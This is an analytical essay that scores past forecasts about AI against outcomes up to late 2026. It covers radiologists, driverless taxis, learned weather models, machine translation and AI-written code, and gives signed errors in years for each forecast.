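The profession has grown. The Mayo Clinic employed 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. Nationally, the American College of Radiology's research institute counted 37,482 radiologists treating patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, in 2023. In 2025 the institute projected 47,119 by 2055, a rise of 26%, even if the number of training posts stays the same. It expected the use of imaging to grow by 17 to 27% over the same period, so the current shortage would persist. These projections mostly extend present rates of training, retirement and population growth, so they are poor evidence of what AI will do by 2055.

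American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Mousa. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated a shortfall of 29% in 2024. Mousa also reports that American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, although consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

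*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, November 2026) reported that radiologists were still in demand after the ten years in Hinton's forecast had passed. The 600-worker shortage in its headline, for the San Francisco Bay Area, is of technologists, who take the images, whereas Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret them.

If hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would be worse. They would have admitted no new trainees from 2017, and by 2026 they would have lost at least five graduating classes of about a thousand each. That is some 5,000 radiologists, or more than a tenth of the American total.

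The table grades Hinton's two predictions against both of his dates.

| What the prediction could mean | Year of the event | Error on the five-year date | Error on the ten-year date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software beats radiologists at one finding on a fixed test | 2017 | −4 | −9 |
| Software beats radiologists across the images they read | not by late 2026 | at least +5 | overdue |
| Hospitals need far fewer radiologists | not by late 2026 | at least +5 | overdue |

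The first row relies on CheXNet, which is weak support. Hinton also said "within" five years, so an early arrival doesn't make his prediction wrong. But "do better than radiologists" most naturally refers to the range of images that radiologists read. On that reading, his prediction was too early, with a proportional error of at least +1 on the five-year date.

### What protected the job?

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, according to Mousa. They also supervise scans, check whether the right scan has been ordered, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Some forecasters understood this early. In a book published after the conference, Gans and his co-authors listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep at least in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overriding the machine. They left open whether radiologists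 would fill these roles.

If software did all the interpretation and everything else stayed the same, each radiologist could handle roughly 1.5 times as many scans. If it halved the time spent on interpretation, each could handle about 1.2 times as many, so a rise of about 20% in the number of scans would be enough to keep every radiologist employed.

The number of scans did rise, and AI may have contributed. José Luis del Cura, a former president of the Spanish radiologists' society, told Xataka that AI had improved image quality and that doctors had responded by requesting more examinations. Palazón said the software was creating more work than it removed. For example, it may flag a nipple on a chest X-ray as a possible tumour, which can lead to further tests.

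Rules also keep a doctor involved. American federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The European Union's AI Act classes diagnostic software as high-risk and requires effective human oversight. Mousa adds that companies have to seek approval again when they retrain an approved model, which slows improvement.

Liability gives hospitals another reason for caution. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, while a radiologist's mistake harms one. Mousa reports that this risk makes insurers reluctant to cover diagnoses made without a doctor. Most of these protections have little to do with how well software reads an image, which is part of why a job can survive the automation of its main task.

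### How Hinton corrected himself

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another ten or fifteen years. In May 2025 he told Steve Lohr of The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to excerpts in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

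That defence doesn't quite fit his original words. A forecast about image analysis alone would not have justified telling people to stop training radiologists.

He was more candid in an interview in June 2026, transcribed in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called it "a bad prediction". He gave two main reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it becomes cheaper, so faster interpretation leads to more scans. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

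Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. He said he had been "way early", and that he didn't know whether there would be more radiologists or fewer. He gave no year, so nobody can check the new forecast against a date. He also remembered making the original remark in a hospital lecture, not in public. He did say it first at a hospital, but he repeated it on stage at a conference of about 600 people.

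### The case that the forecast was nearly right

Some hospital executives think the remaining obstacle is legal. In 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals said that AI could replace many radiologists if the rules allowed it. If he is right, Hinton's forecast of capability was roughly correct and regulation explains much of the delay. But hospital executives have a financial incentive to favor this view, because radiologists are expensive. MASAI didn't test whether patients do as well when software reads images without a radiologist, and he would need a trial showing that they do, across much more than mammography.

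Britain is running a larger trial called EDITH, which the government announced in 2025. It will involve nearly 700,000 women and test whether AI can replace one of the two specialists who read each mammogram. If it can, radiologists would save many hours. The savings would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

Many radiologists also expect software to take over part of their work. *An international survey on AI in radiology*, published in 2021, found that 47% of about 1,000 radiologists and trainees expected AI to replace radiologists partially in the longer term, while only 3% expected full replacement. Respondents with advanced knowledge of AI were more likely to expect partial replacement. The radiologist who runs MRI Questions wrote around 2022 that he had no doubt computers would read scans faster and more accurately than the best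 radiologists within a decade, which would be by about 2032.

### Did the forecast put students off?

Langlotz wrote that the predictions made medical students hesitate, but he cited no data. The trainee in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of the predictions. The editor of Applied Radiology reported dozens of worried enquiries from students, trainees and practising radiologists.

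Surveys suggest the worry was widespread. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper. Of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first, about one in six would not do so because of anxiety about AI. Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British students for a 2020 paper, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. The worry may have eased by 2023. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, only 11% of 281 respondents agreed that AI could replace radiologists, though the students and the question were different.

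None of these surveys followed students to see which specialty they chose, and none could separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of the many similar ones. The record number of training posts in 2025 doesn't show whether the forecasts deterred students either, because it is the number of places hospitals offered, not the number of students who wanted them. If the forecasts did deter some students, they contributed to the shortage of radiologists that now makes the forecasts look so wrong.

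## How far off were the forecasts of driverless cars?

The best-known forecasts of driverless cars came too early, but an influential 2004 book was more pessimistic. In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers could take over. They expected people to keep jobs such as driving a truck in traffic. A driver turning left across oncoming cars has to weigh so many things at once that they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior".

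That view was reasonable at the time. In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, away from traffic, and the best one covered just over seven miles of a course of about 140. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person behind the wheel to take over when needed.

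Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their forecast can't be scored as a number of years early or late. Like David Levy on Go, they wrongly assumed that programmers would have to write down what skilled people know. Google's engineers instead relied on detailed maps, laser sensors and software trained on examples. Levy and Murnane have been right so far about truck driving as a job, because people still drive nearly all trucks.

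### What the companies promised

Once Google's cars were on the road, executives began to name dates. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at the signing of California's self-driving law in September 2012 that you could count on one hand the years until "ordinary people can experience this". That meant by 2017, though he didn't say that people would be able to buy one by then.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told a TED audience in March 2015 that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This implied a date of autumn 2019, although he was stating an aim, and partly joking. A year later he told another audience that the wait for driverless cars might be three years in some places and thirty in others.

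Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has given so many dates that lists of his forecasts differ in which ones they include. The table includes two. In December 2015 he told Fortune that he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years", and in April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year.

| Speaker | Made in | Event | Forecast year | Signed error by late 2026 |
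|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in a driverless car | by 2017 | +3 |
| Urmson, Google | 2015 | His son doesn't need a driving licence | 2019 | at least +7 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy for Tesla's cars | about 2017 | at least +9 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | Ford has a high-volume car with no steering wheel in a ride service | 2021 | at least +5 |
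| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | by 2021 | at least +5 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Its robotaxis operate at scale in dense cities | 2019 | at least +7 |
| Musk, Tesla | 2019 | Tesla has over a million robotaxis | 2020 | at least +6 |

Every forecast in the table was too early. Brin's looks best because he set the easiest test. It would be exactly right if rides with an employee in the driver's seat counted, because Waymo, formerly Google's project, began giving them to families near Phoenix in 2017. Musk's look worst relative to how far ahead he was forecasting. His 2019 forecast was for one year ahead and has missed by at least six years, a proportional error of at least +6, compared with +0.6 for Brin's.

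Several of these statements were also plans that the companies could abandon, and the companies wanted to impress investors. Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022, three years after its chief executive admitted, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." General Motors' subsidiary Cruise opened a service in San Francisco, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Brooks (2026), recounts that General Motors suspended operations in late 2023 and disbanded Cruise in December 2024. We may therefore never know how many years off the Ford and General Motors forecasts were.

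### Which event should count?

In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the first American taxi service that carried the general public with nobody in the driver's seat, in the suburbs of Phoenix. By March 2026 it was selling rides in ten American cities, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026). A private car that can drive itself anywhere still doesn't exist, and people still drive the great majority of taxis.

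The next table applies the executives' dates to each of these four events, whatever the speakers had in mind.

| Event | Year | Forecasts for 2017 (Brin, Musk) | Forecasts for 2019 (Urmson, General Motors) | Forecast for 2020 (Musk) | Forecasts for 2021 (Ford, Lyft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis open to the public in one urban area | 2020 | +3 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The same in ten US cities | 2026 | +9 | +7 | +6 | +5 |
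| A private car that drives itself anywhere | not by late 2026 | at least +9 | at least +7 | at least +6 | at least +5 |
| Most taxi rides are driverless | not by late 2026 | at least +9 | at least +7 | at least +6 | at least +5 |

The forecasters did rather well on the first row. "Driverless cars by 2020" was correct if it meant a taxi service in one suburb with wide roads and little rain, but few people who read those forecasts at the time pictured anything so small. On the other three rows, every date is at least five years too early.

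The ten-city row depends on Waymo alone. In May 2024 it sold 50,000 rides a week, and by March 2026 it sold 500,000. In December 2026 it had 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Growth may have slowed since the spring, because in November the company still reported "over half a million trips each week" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). In California, where the regulator publishes figures, Hubbard counted about 357,000 rides a week in September (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak, in April.

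Amazon's Zoox is a distant second. It runs small carriage-like vehicles in Las Vegas, where Uber customers can now hail them, and in part of San Francisco. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the San Francisco service was still not really available to the public.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety operators in the cars and removed them in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). It has since opened limited services in other cities in Texas and Florida. Its taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, whereas Waymo's drive about 50 million every three months. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in November, against Waymo's 1,321, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day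 ever* (2026) acknowledges that a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Even if all 1,507 were, Tesla would be far short of the million that Musk predicted for 2020.

Privately owned driverless cars are closer than they were. In November Tesla invited selected customers to buy its two-seat Cybercab for personal use, with deliveries planned for December in five Texas cities where its taxis already run. Owners of other Teslas may be able to let them drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Tesla's taxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Those zones cover parts of cities and mostly leave out highways. Urmson's son would still have needed to take a driving test if his car could drive itself only in those zones.

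Driverless cars are even further from displacing human drivers. Uber provides more than a million trips an hour worldwide, about twice as many as Waymo provides in a week. Waymo also doesn't yet appear to cover its costs. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on sales of $372 million between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In those months, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger.

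### The cautious forecasters

Some experts gave later dates while the companies were making their promises. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, said at the CES electronics fair that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5 automation, in which a car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions that a person could. A Level 4 car can drive itself only within a set area or in set conditions. Pratt thought it likely that several manufacturers would have Level 4 cars operating in particular places within a decade (by January 2027).

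Pratt has been right about both events, though he gave a date only for the easier one. By December 2026 Tesla and Zoox were carrying passengers in driverless cars they had built themselves, and Hyundai-backed Motional had just removed the safety drivers from its taxis in Las Vegas. An executive who promised "autonomous cars" did not specify which of the two events he meant.

The forecast by Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, is harder to judge. Around the start of 2017 he told the San Diego Union-Tribune that driverless cars were 10 to 15 years away (2027 to 2032), two or three times as long as the car companies were claiming. If he meant taxis in one urban area, his forecast was 7 to 12 years too late. If he meant cars that people own and take anywhere, it is still open. In the same interview he predicted that children born then would never get to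 drive a car, but they can apply for licences from about 2033 and will probably still want to.

At a Wired conference in London in 2013, Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had worked on Google's car project, predicted that robotaxis would reach the city on 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he explains that he gave the exact day as a joke but based it on his real predictions. He calls the result "impossibly spot on" because three companies were waiting for regulators' permission as the day approached.

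But no Londoner could hail a robotaxi on that day. Britain had opened a permit scheme for driverless services on 15 May, but Popa's (2026) *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* reports that no operator in London had finished the scheme's first stage by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began to carry paying passengers on 3 September, ten weeks after Templeton's date, with a licensed driver in every car. During a demonstration two days earlier, the driver had to take over briefly at a junction near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*.

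A service with nobody at the wheel also needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no such service had opened anywhere in Europe. Waymo had hoped to start in London by September, but Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) now puts the launch in 2027 at the earliest. If it starts then, Templeton's signed error will be +1 year (too early) on a horizon of nearly 13, a proportional error of about +0.08, which is still far smaller than any of the executives' errors.

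### Brooks's dates and the dispute over 2032

Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them in public every year since. For most events he gave a "no earlier than" year.

| Event | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, Cruise in San Francisco in 2022 |
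| Similar services over wider areas in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten cities in 2026 |
| Similar services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 |
| A service in one major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | disputed |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | not yet |

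The first date was correct if a suburb of Phoenix doesn't count as a major city, and wrong by less than three months if it does. Brooks has already said the 2028 date will hold, because he expected Waymo to finish 2026 in ten major cities and couldn't see it growing fivefold in a year. With 15 cities, it would only have to grow a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely.

A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes sooner. Brooks wrote that a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would not appear before 2021. None has, and he will still be right if none ever does. His dates therefore can't be too early in the sense used for the executives, and a long list of correct ones doesn't show that he knew when anything would happen. The list was still informative in 2018, when several companies were promising driverless cars sooner than his dates allowed.

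Only one of his predictions about self-driving cars had a latest date as well as an earliest one, so only that one could prove too early. He expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031 to reserve it for driverless cars. He now thinks this prediction is in "grave danger", since no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered such a ban, and it may well have been too early.

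Brooks's 2032 date is the one that critics attack. They point out that Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and that customers can choose where to get in and out within the service area. If that service fulfills his prediction, his date was eight years too late, a proportional error of about −0.57.

Brooks replies that Waymo's cars aren't driverless in the sense that everyone meant in 2018. The companies were then promising cars with no driver on board and no remote driver giving instructions. He writes that three groups of people help Waymo's cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, and gig workers close doors that passengers left open. Remote staff respond to queries from the cars and can tell a car, for example, to turn left instead of right.

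According to the California figures, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about four times for every 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Intervening once every 200 miles is a very different job from driving a taxi, but a company that has to pay people to stand by can't save the driver's whole wage. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether the business is profitable.

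The critics have the better case on the wording. Brooks's prediction is for a "driverless 'taxi' service" with free choice of stops, "even in a restricted geographical area", and doesn't mention remote help. He has also applied his objection unevenly. He now accepts services with remote helpers for the fifty-city date, because the world has "changed out from under" him, but that prediction looks safe whether or not he counts them. He still applies the stricter test to the 2032 date, where his prediction would otherwise be wrong.

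The stricter test may still be the right one for judging what people expected in 2018, but it has to apply to the executives' forecasts too. If remote help is allowed, Brin was three years too early and Brooks eight years too late. If remote help disqualifies Waymo, nobody has yet opened a driverless taxi service, so Brin was at least nine years too early and Brooks's 2032 date has not been proved wrong.

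### Why a good demonstration wasn't enough

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol and still won the match. A driverless taxi service can't work to that standard, because a single bad failure can kill somebody or close the company, as happened to Cruise. The cars therefore have to cope with a great many rare situations.

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation on the road, such as a mattress in the lane or a policeman waving traffic through a red light, and that a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will then meet one of them about every thousand miles. A 20-mile demonstration has a 98% chance of including none, so the car may look finished when it can't handle any of them. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months will meet about 50,000. Fixing one kind solves a thousandth of the problem, and the next kind may need quite different work.

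Proving the cars safe enough also takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Google's 140,000 miles in 2010 were about one two-thousandth of that. Waymo's driverless total reached 271 million miles in June 2026.

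Its record over those miles is good. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports Waymo's own comparison, in which its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. Waymo has an interest in the result, but figures from California's regulator, which count every contact however slight, also show improvement. The rate in the third quarter of 2026 was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters published in that format. The London committee was not convinced that the American results would carry over to London's streets.

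Even if driverless cars rarely fail on average, they can cause trouble when many fail at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to follow the local rule, which is to treat a junction with dark lights as if it had a stop sign on every side. But the cars sometimes first sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the requests had come in faster than its staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions, other Waymos queued behind them, and in places they blocked the road. The company suspended the service and had its cars pull over.

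A rough calculation shows how the queue could build up. Brooks guesses that about 1,000 Waymos were on the road. If each averages ten miles an hour and needs help once every 200 miles, the staff get 50 requests an hour. If the traffic lights go out, each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes, and one crossing in ten leads to a request, they get 1,200 an hour. A company that had hired for the ordinary load would need 24 times as many people. A thousand human drivers would have met the same dark junctions, but each could have decided how to cross without remote help.

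Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when it was smaller, and that they had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts. It promised an update that would tell the cars about an outage so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks compares the requests to a debugging feature that engineers would normally expect to no longer need by the time of a large launch. In his view, the number of cars had grown faster than their ability to operate without help.

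Other rare situations have caused trouble since. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, and San Antonio had no service for five months.

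Roadworks have been the most persistent problem. On 18 May seven Waymos drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. The company took its cars off freeways, recalled all 3,871 of them for a software update and began to return to freeways at the end of July. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three cars drove into another construction zone on 5 November, and that one tried to get past police cars holding back traffic the next day. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

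A forecaster who considered freeway driving solved when Waymo launched it in 2025 would have had to retract that judgment twice within a year. The California DMV has barred Waymo from freeways and wants evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The department has not set a date for lifting it.

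## Do weather forecasting, translation and programming show the same errors?

Forecasts about Go were mostly too late and Hinton's about radiologists was too early, perhaps because performance at Go is easy to score, whereas radiology is a job. If that is the reason, experts should also have been too late about weather forecasting, because meteorologists check every forecast against the weather that follows, and too early about translation and programming, which people do for a living. The forecasts in these three fields mostly err in those directions. But the famous translation forecast was about hand-written rules, not machine learning. The best-known programming forecast may have come true roughly on time at the forecaster's own company, and the weather program that machine learning has outscored is still in use.

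### How computers forecast the weather

The established method in weather forecasting is a program called a numerical or physics-based model. Lewis Fry Richardson tried the calculation by hand in 1922, and meteorologists first did it by computer in 1950. *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues, 2021) describes the modern version.

A weather centre collects millions of observations a day from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. These leave large gaps, so the centre combines them with a recent forecast to estimate the temperature, pressure and wind in every box of a grid that covers the globe. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. A supercomputer then uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how each box will change over a short interval, and repeats this until it has covered the coming days. The grid is too coarse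 to simulate a single small cloud, so the model uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box. Finally, the centre statistically corrects for the model's known biases.

Engineers have improved every part of the weather forecasting process for decades. By 2021 the best models could predict a hurricane's track to within 150 kilometres up to four days ahead, so a learned system had to beat forecasts that were already good and still improving.

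A learned model starts from the same kind of estimate of the atmosphere, but it predicts the next state with a neural network trained on decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. Google DeepMind's GraphCast uses the current state and the one from six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the current state for the next step, and the model repeats this for forty steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

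### What experts expected of learned weather models

Schultz and colleagues, eight researchers at a German supercomputing centre, asked in February 2021 whether deep learning could take over every step of weather forecasting, from raw observations to finished forecast. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physics-based models would one day become obsolete, but wrote that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed before this goal comes into reach". They thought nobody could yet say whether deep learning would ever replace most of the existing systems.

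They had good reasons for caution. The few attempts to replace the whole chain had produced forecasts no more than about a day ahead or had used only a small part of the available data. A network also needs many examples, and the most damaging weather is rare. Any one place in Germany, for example, has fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain in a decade. A network that learns only from data may also produce forecasts that break the laws of physics.

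Other specialists seem to have been at least as doubtful. According to *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023), a review of the field, experts commonly thought that forecasting several days ahead was too hard for deep learning and that the existing models were too good for it to beat. The review describes the rise of learned models as "quick and unexpected".

GraphCast appeared in December 2022, 22 months after the paper by Schultz and colleagues. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the most accurate physics-based system of its type on 90% of 1,380 targets, each a single quantity at a given forecast range. The model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Its forecasts also improved predictions of tropical cyclones and extreme temperatures, the rare events that had looked like an obstacle.

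GraphCast's developers ran that comparison themselves. The review of the field gave a more cautious assessment of GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and two other learned models that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was running at the time. It described their forecasts as similar in quality to the best physics-based ones, with noticeable errors in intensity at longer ranges. Even similar quality was far more than most experts had expected so soon.

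The experts were therefore too late on capability, but we can't tell by how many years because Schultz and colleagues named no date. They could also defend what they wrote, because GraphCast may have been one of the breakthroughs they had in mind, and because they asked about the whole forecasting chain, whereas GraphCast doesn't do its own data assimilation.

The second defence exposes a more interesting mistake. Schultz and colleagues thought deep learning was better suited to taking over the whole forecasting chain than to replacing the physics-based model in the middle, but GraphCast succeeded by replacing that model. It could do so because weather centres had already run physics-based models over decades of old observations to reconstruct the past state of the atmosphere everywhere. This reconstruction, called reanalysis, gave the neural network a complete and tidy record to learn from,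 just as the record of strong players' games had helped AlphaGo.

### Why the physics-based model is still running

Deployment took about two more years. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside those from its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and said that making a forecast took about a thousandth of the energy.

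"Up to 20%" describes the best cases. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) gives a better summary, with the learned model's errors 5 to 15% below the physics-based model's for most variables, both at the surface and higher up. ECMWF built both systems, so it had less reason than an outside company to overstate the new one's accuracy. ECMWF also reports in its newsletter that the learned forecasts are less "jumpy", meaning the prediction for a given day changes less from one run to the next.

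A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so weather centres also run many slightly different forecasts and look at how much they differ. Schultz and colleagues had thought learned models were a long way from doing this as well as physics-based ones. ECMWF put a learned version with 51 forecasts into service on 1 July 2025 and again reported gains of up to 20%, though the learned version runs at a lower resolution (ECMWF, 2025).

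Schultz and colleagues correctly predicted one requirement of learned weather forecasting, that physical constraints be built into the networks. The operational version of AIFS keeps some of its outputs within physically possible limits, which substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

AIFS hasn't displaced ECMWF's physics-based system. ECMWF runs the two side by side, and it scheduled another upgrade of the physics-based one for May 2026. AIFS also depends on that system. It was trained on reanalysis and on the starting estimates that ECMWF made for past forecasts, and data assimilation with the physics-based model still supplies the starting conditions for each new forecast. ECMWF evaluates the learned ensemble partly against the physics-based system's estimates of what the weather was,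 and partly against direct measurements. The thousandfold energy saving therefore applies to only one step of the forecasting process, and the other steps still need a supercomputer.

Weather forecasting has a clear score, one owner and no licensed profession to object, so it meets all the conditions for a quick switch from an engineered program to a learned one. But the physics-based model is still in use because the learned models are trained partly on data it produces.

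### The translation forecast of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed an audience in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact" (IBM, *701 Translator*, 1954). Cuthbert Hurd of IBM told The New York Times that the company would design a machine specially for translation and have it ready in three to five years (Plumb, 1954). The five years in both forecasts ended in January 1959.

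This forecast was about replacing human translators with a program of hand-written rules, so, like Simon's about chess, it is a precedent and not a prediction about machine learning. The computer stored 250 Russian words with their English equivalents and attached numbered tags to some of them. For example, to translate *gyeneral mayor* as "major general", the linguists gave the first word tag 21 and the second tag 110. They then wrote a rule that when the computer reached a word tagged 110, it should check for an earlier word tagged 21 and, if there was one, reverse the two. Six such rules covered every sentence in the demonstration.

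The linguists had written the sentences and the rules to fit each other, so the demonstration could not show how well the method would translate a page of ordinary Russian. Dostert admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he estimated that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing, and Hutchins (2004), a historian of machine translation, found a press report in which a hundred rules would cover 20,000 words. That is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. Each added word can change the meaning of the words around it, so the number of cases grows much faster than the dictionary. IBM's announcement gave the example of "charleyhorse", which means a muscle cramp and can't be translated from the separate meanings of "Charley" and "horse".

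Twelve years later, opinion reversed. In November 1966 a committee known as ALPAC published a report on machine translation that, according to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, ended substantial funding for the research in the United States for some twenty years. Hutchins writes that the public and other scientists concluded that machine translation was hopeless. That judgement included no date to check, but anyone who took it to mean "never" made the opposite error to Dostert's. Ken Thompson may have over-corrected in the same way about chess. The loss of funding probably also delayed progress, so Dostert's prediction may have failed partly because of the committee's report, as well as because the problem was difficult.

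In late 2016 Google began to move its translation service from statistical matching of phrases to a neural network trained on texts paired with their translations. Measured to that year, Dostert's five-year prediction was 57 years too early, a proportional error of more than +11, compared with +3 for Simon. That is a demanding test, because people were already using free translation websites in the late 1990s. Dostert's wording would also allow that earlier date, by which he was still nearly 40 years too early.

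Dostert's forecast was about capability and perhaps deployment, not translators' jobs, so what later happened to the profession isn't evidence for or against it. He wanted the machine to translate the growing number of Soviet books and journals that too few Americans could read. A program that fulfilled his forecast could have increased the amount of translation without taking work from anybody.

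### Would AI write 90% of the code?

Forecasts about programming cover much shorter periods. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first forecast period ended in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

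He said programmers would still be needed at those dates to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive while such tasks remained. He thought AI would "eventually" take over those tasks too, but gave no year, so his dates apply to the deployment of AI and not to the displacement of programmers.

Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. The most favourable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own. At the Dreamforce software conference in October 2025, he said his 90% prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic. In June 2026 the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its products and internal tools) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. "More than 80%" could mean 90%, so the figure is consistent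 with Amodei's claim but doesn't confirm it.

The figures for programming in general are much lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, noted in February 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was responsible for about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the website where many programmers store their work. This figure leaves out other AI tools and AI-written code that programmers saved under their own names, so AI's true share was higher, but it would have had to be more than twenty times higher to reach 90%.

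| Reading of Amodei's forecast | Forecast date | Evidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the code at Anthropic | by September 2025 | Amodei's statement in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | about 0 if Amodei was right; at least +0.7 years if the share had not reached 90% by May |
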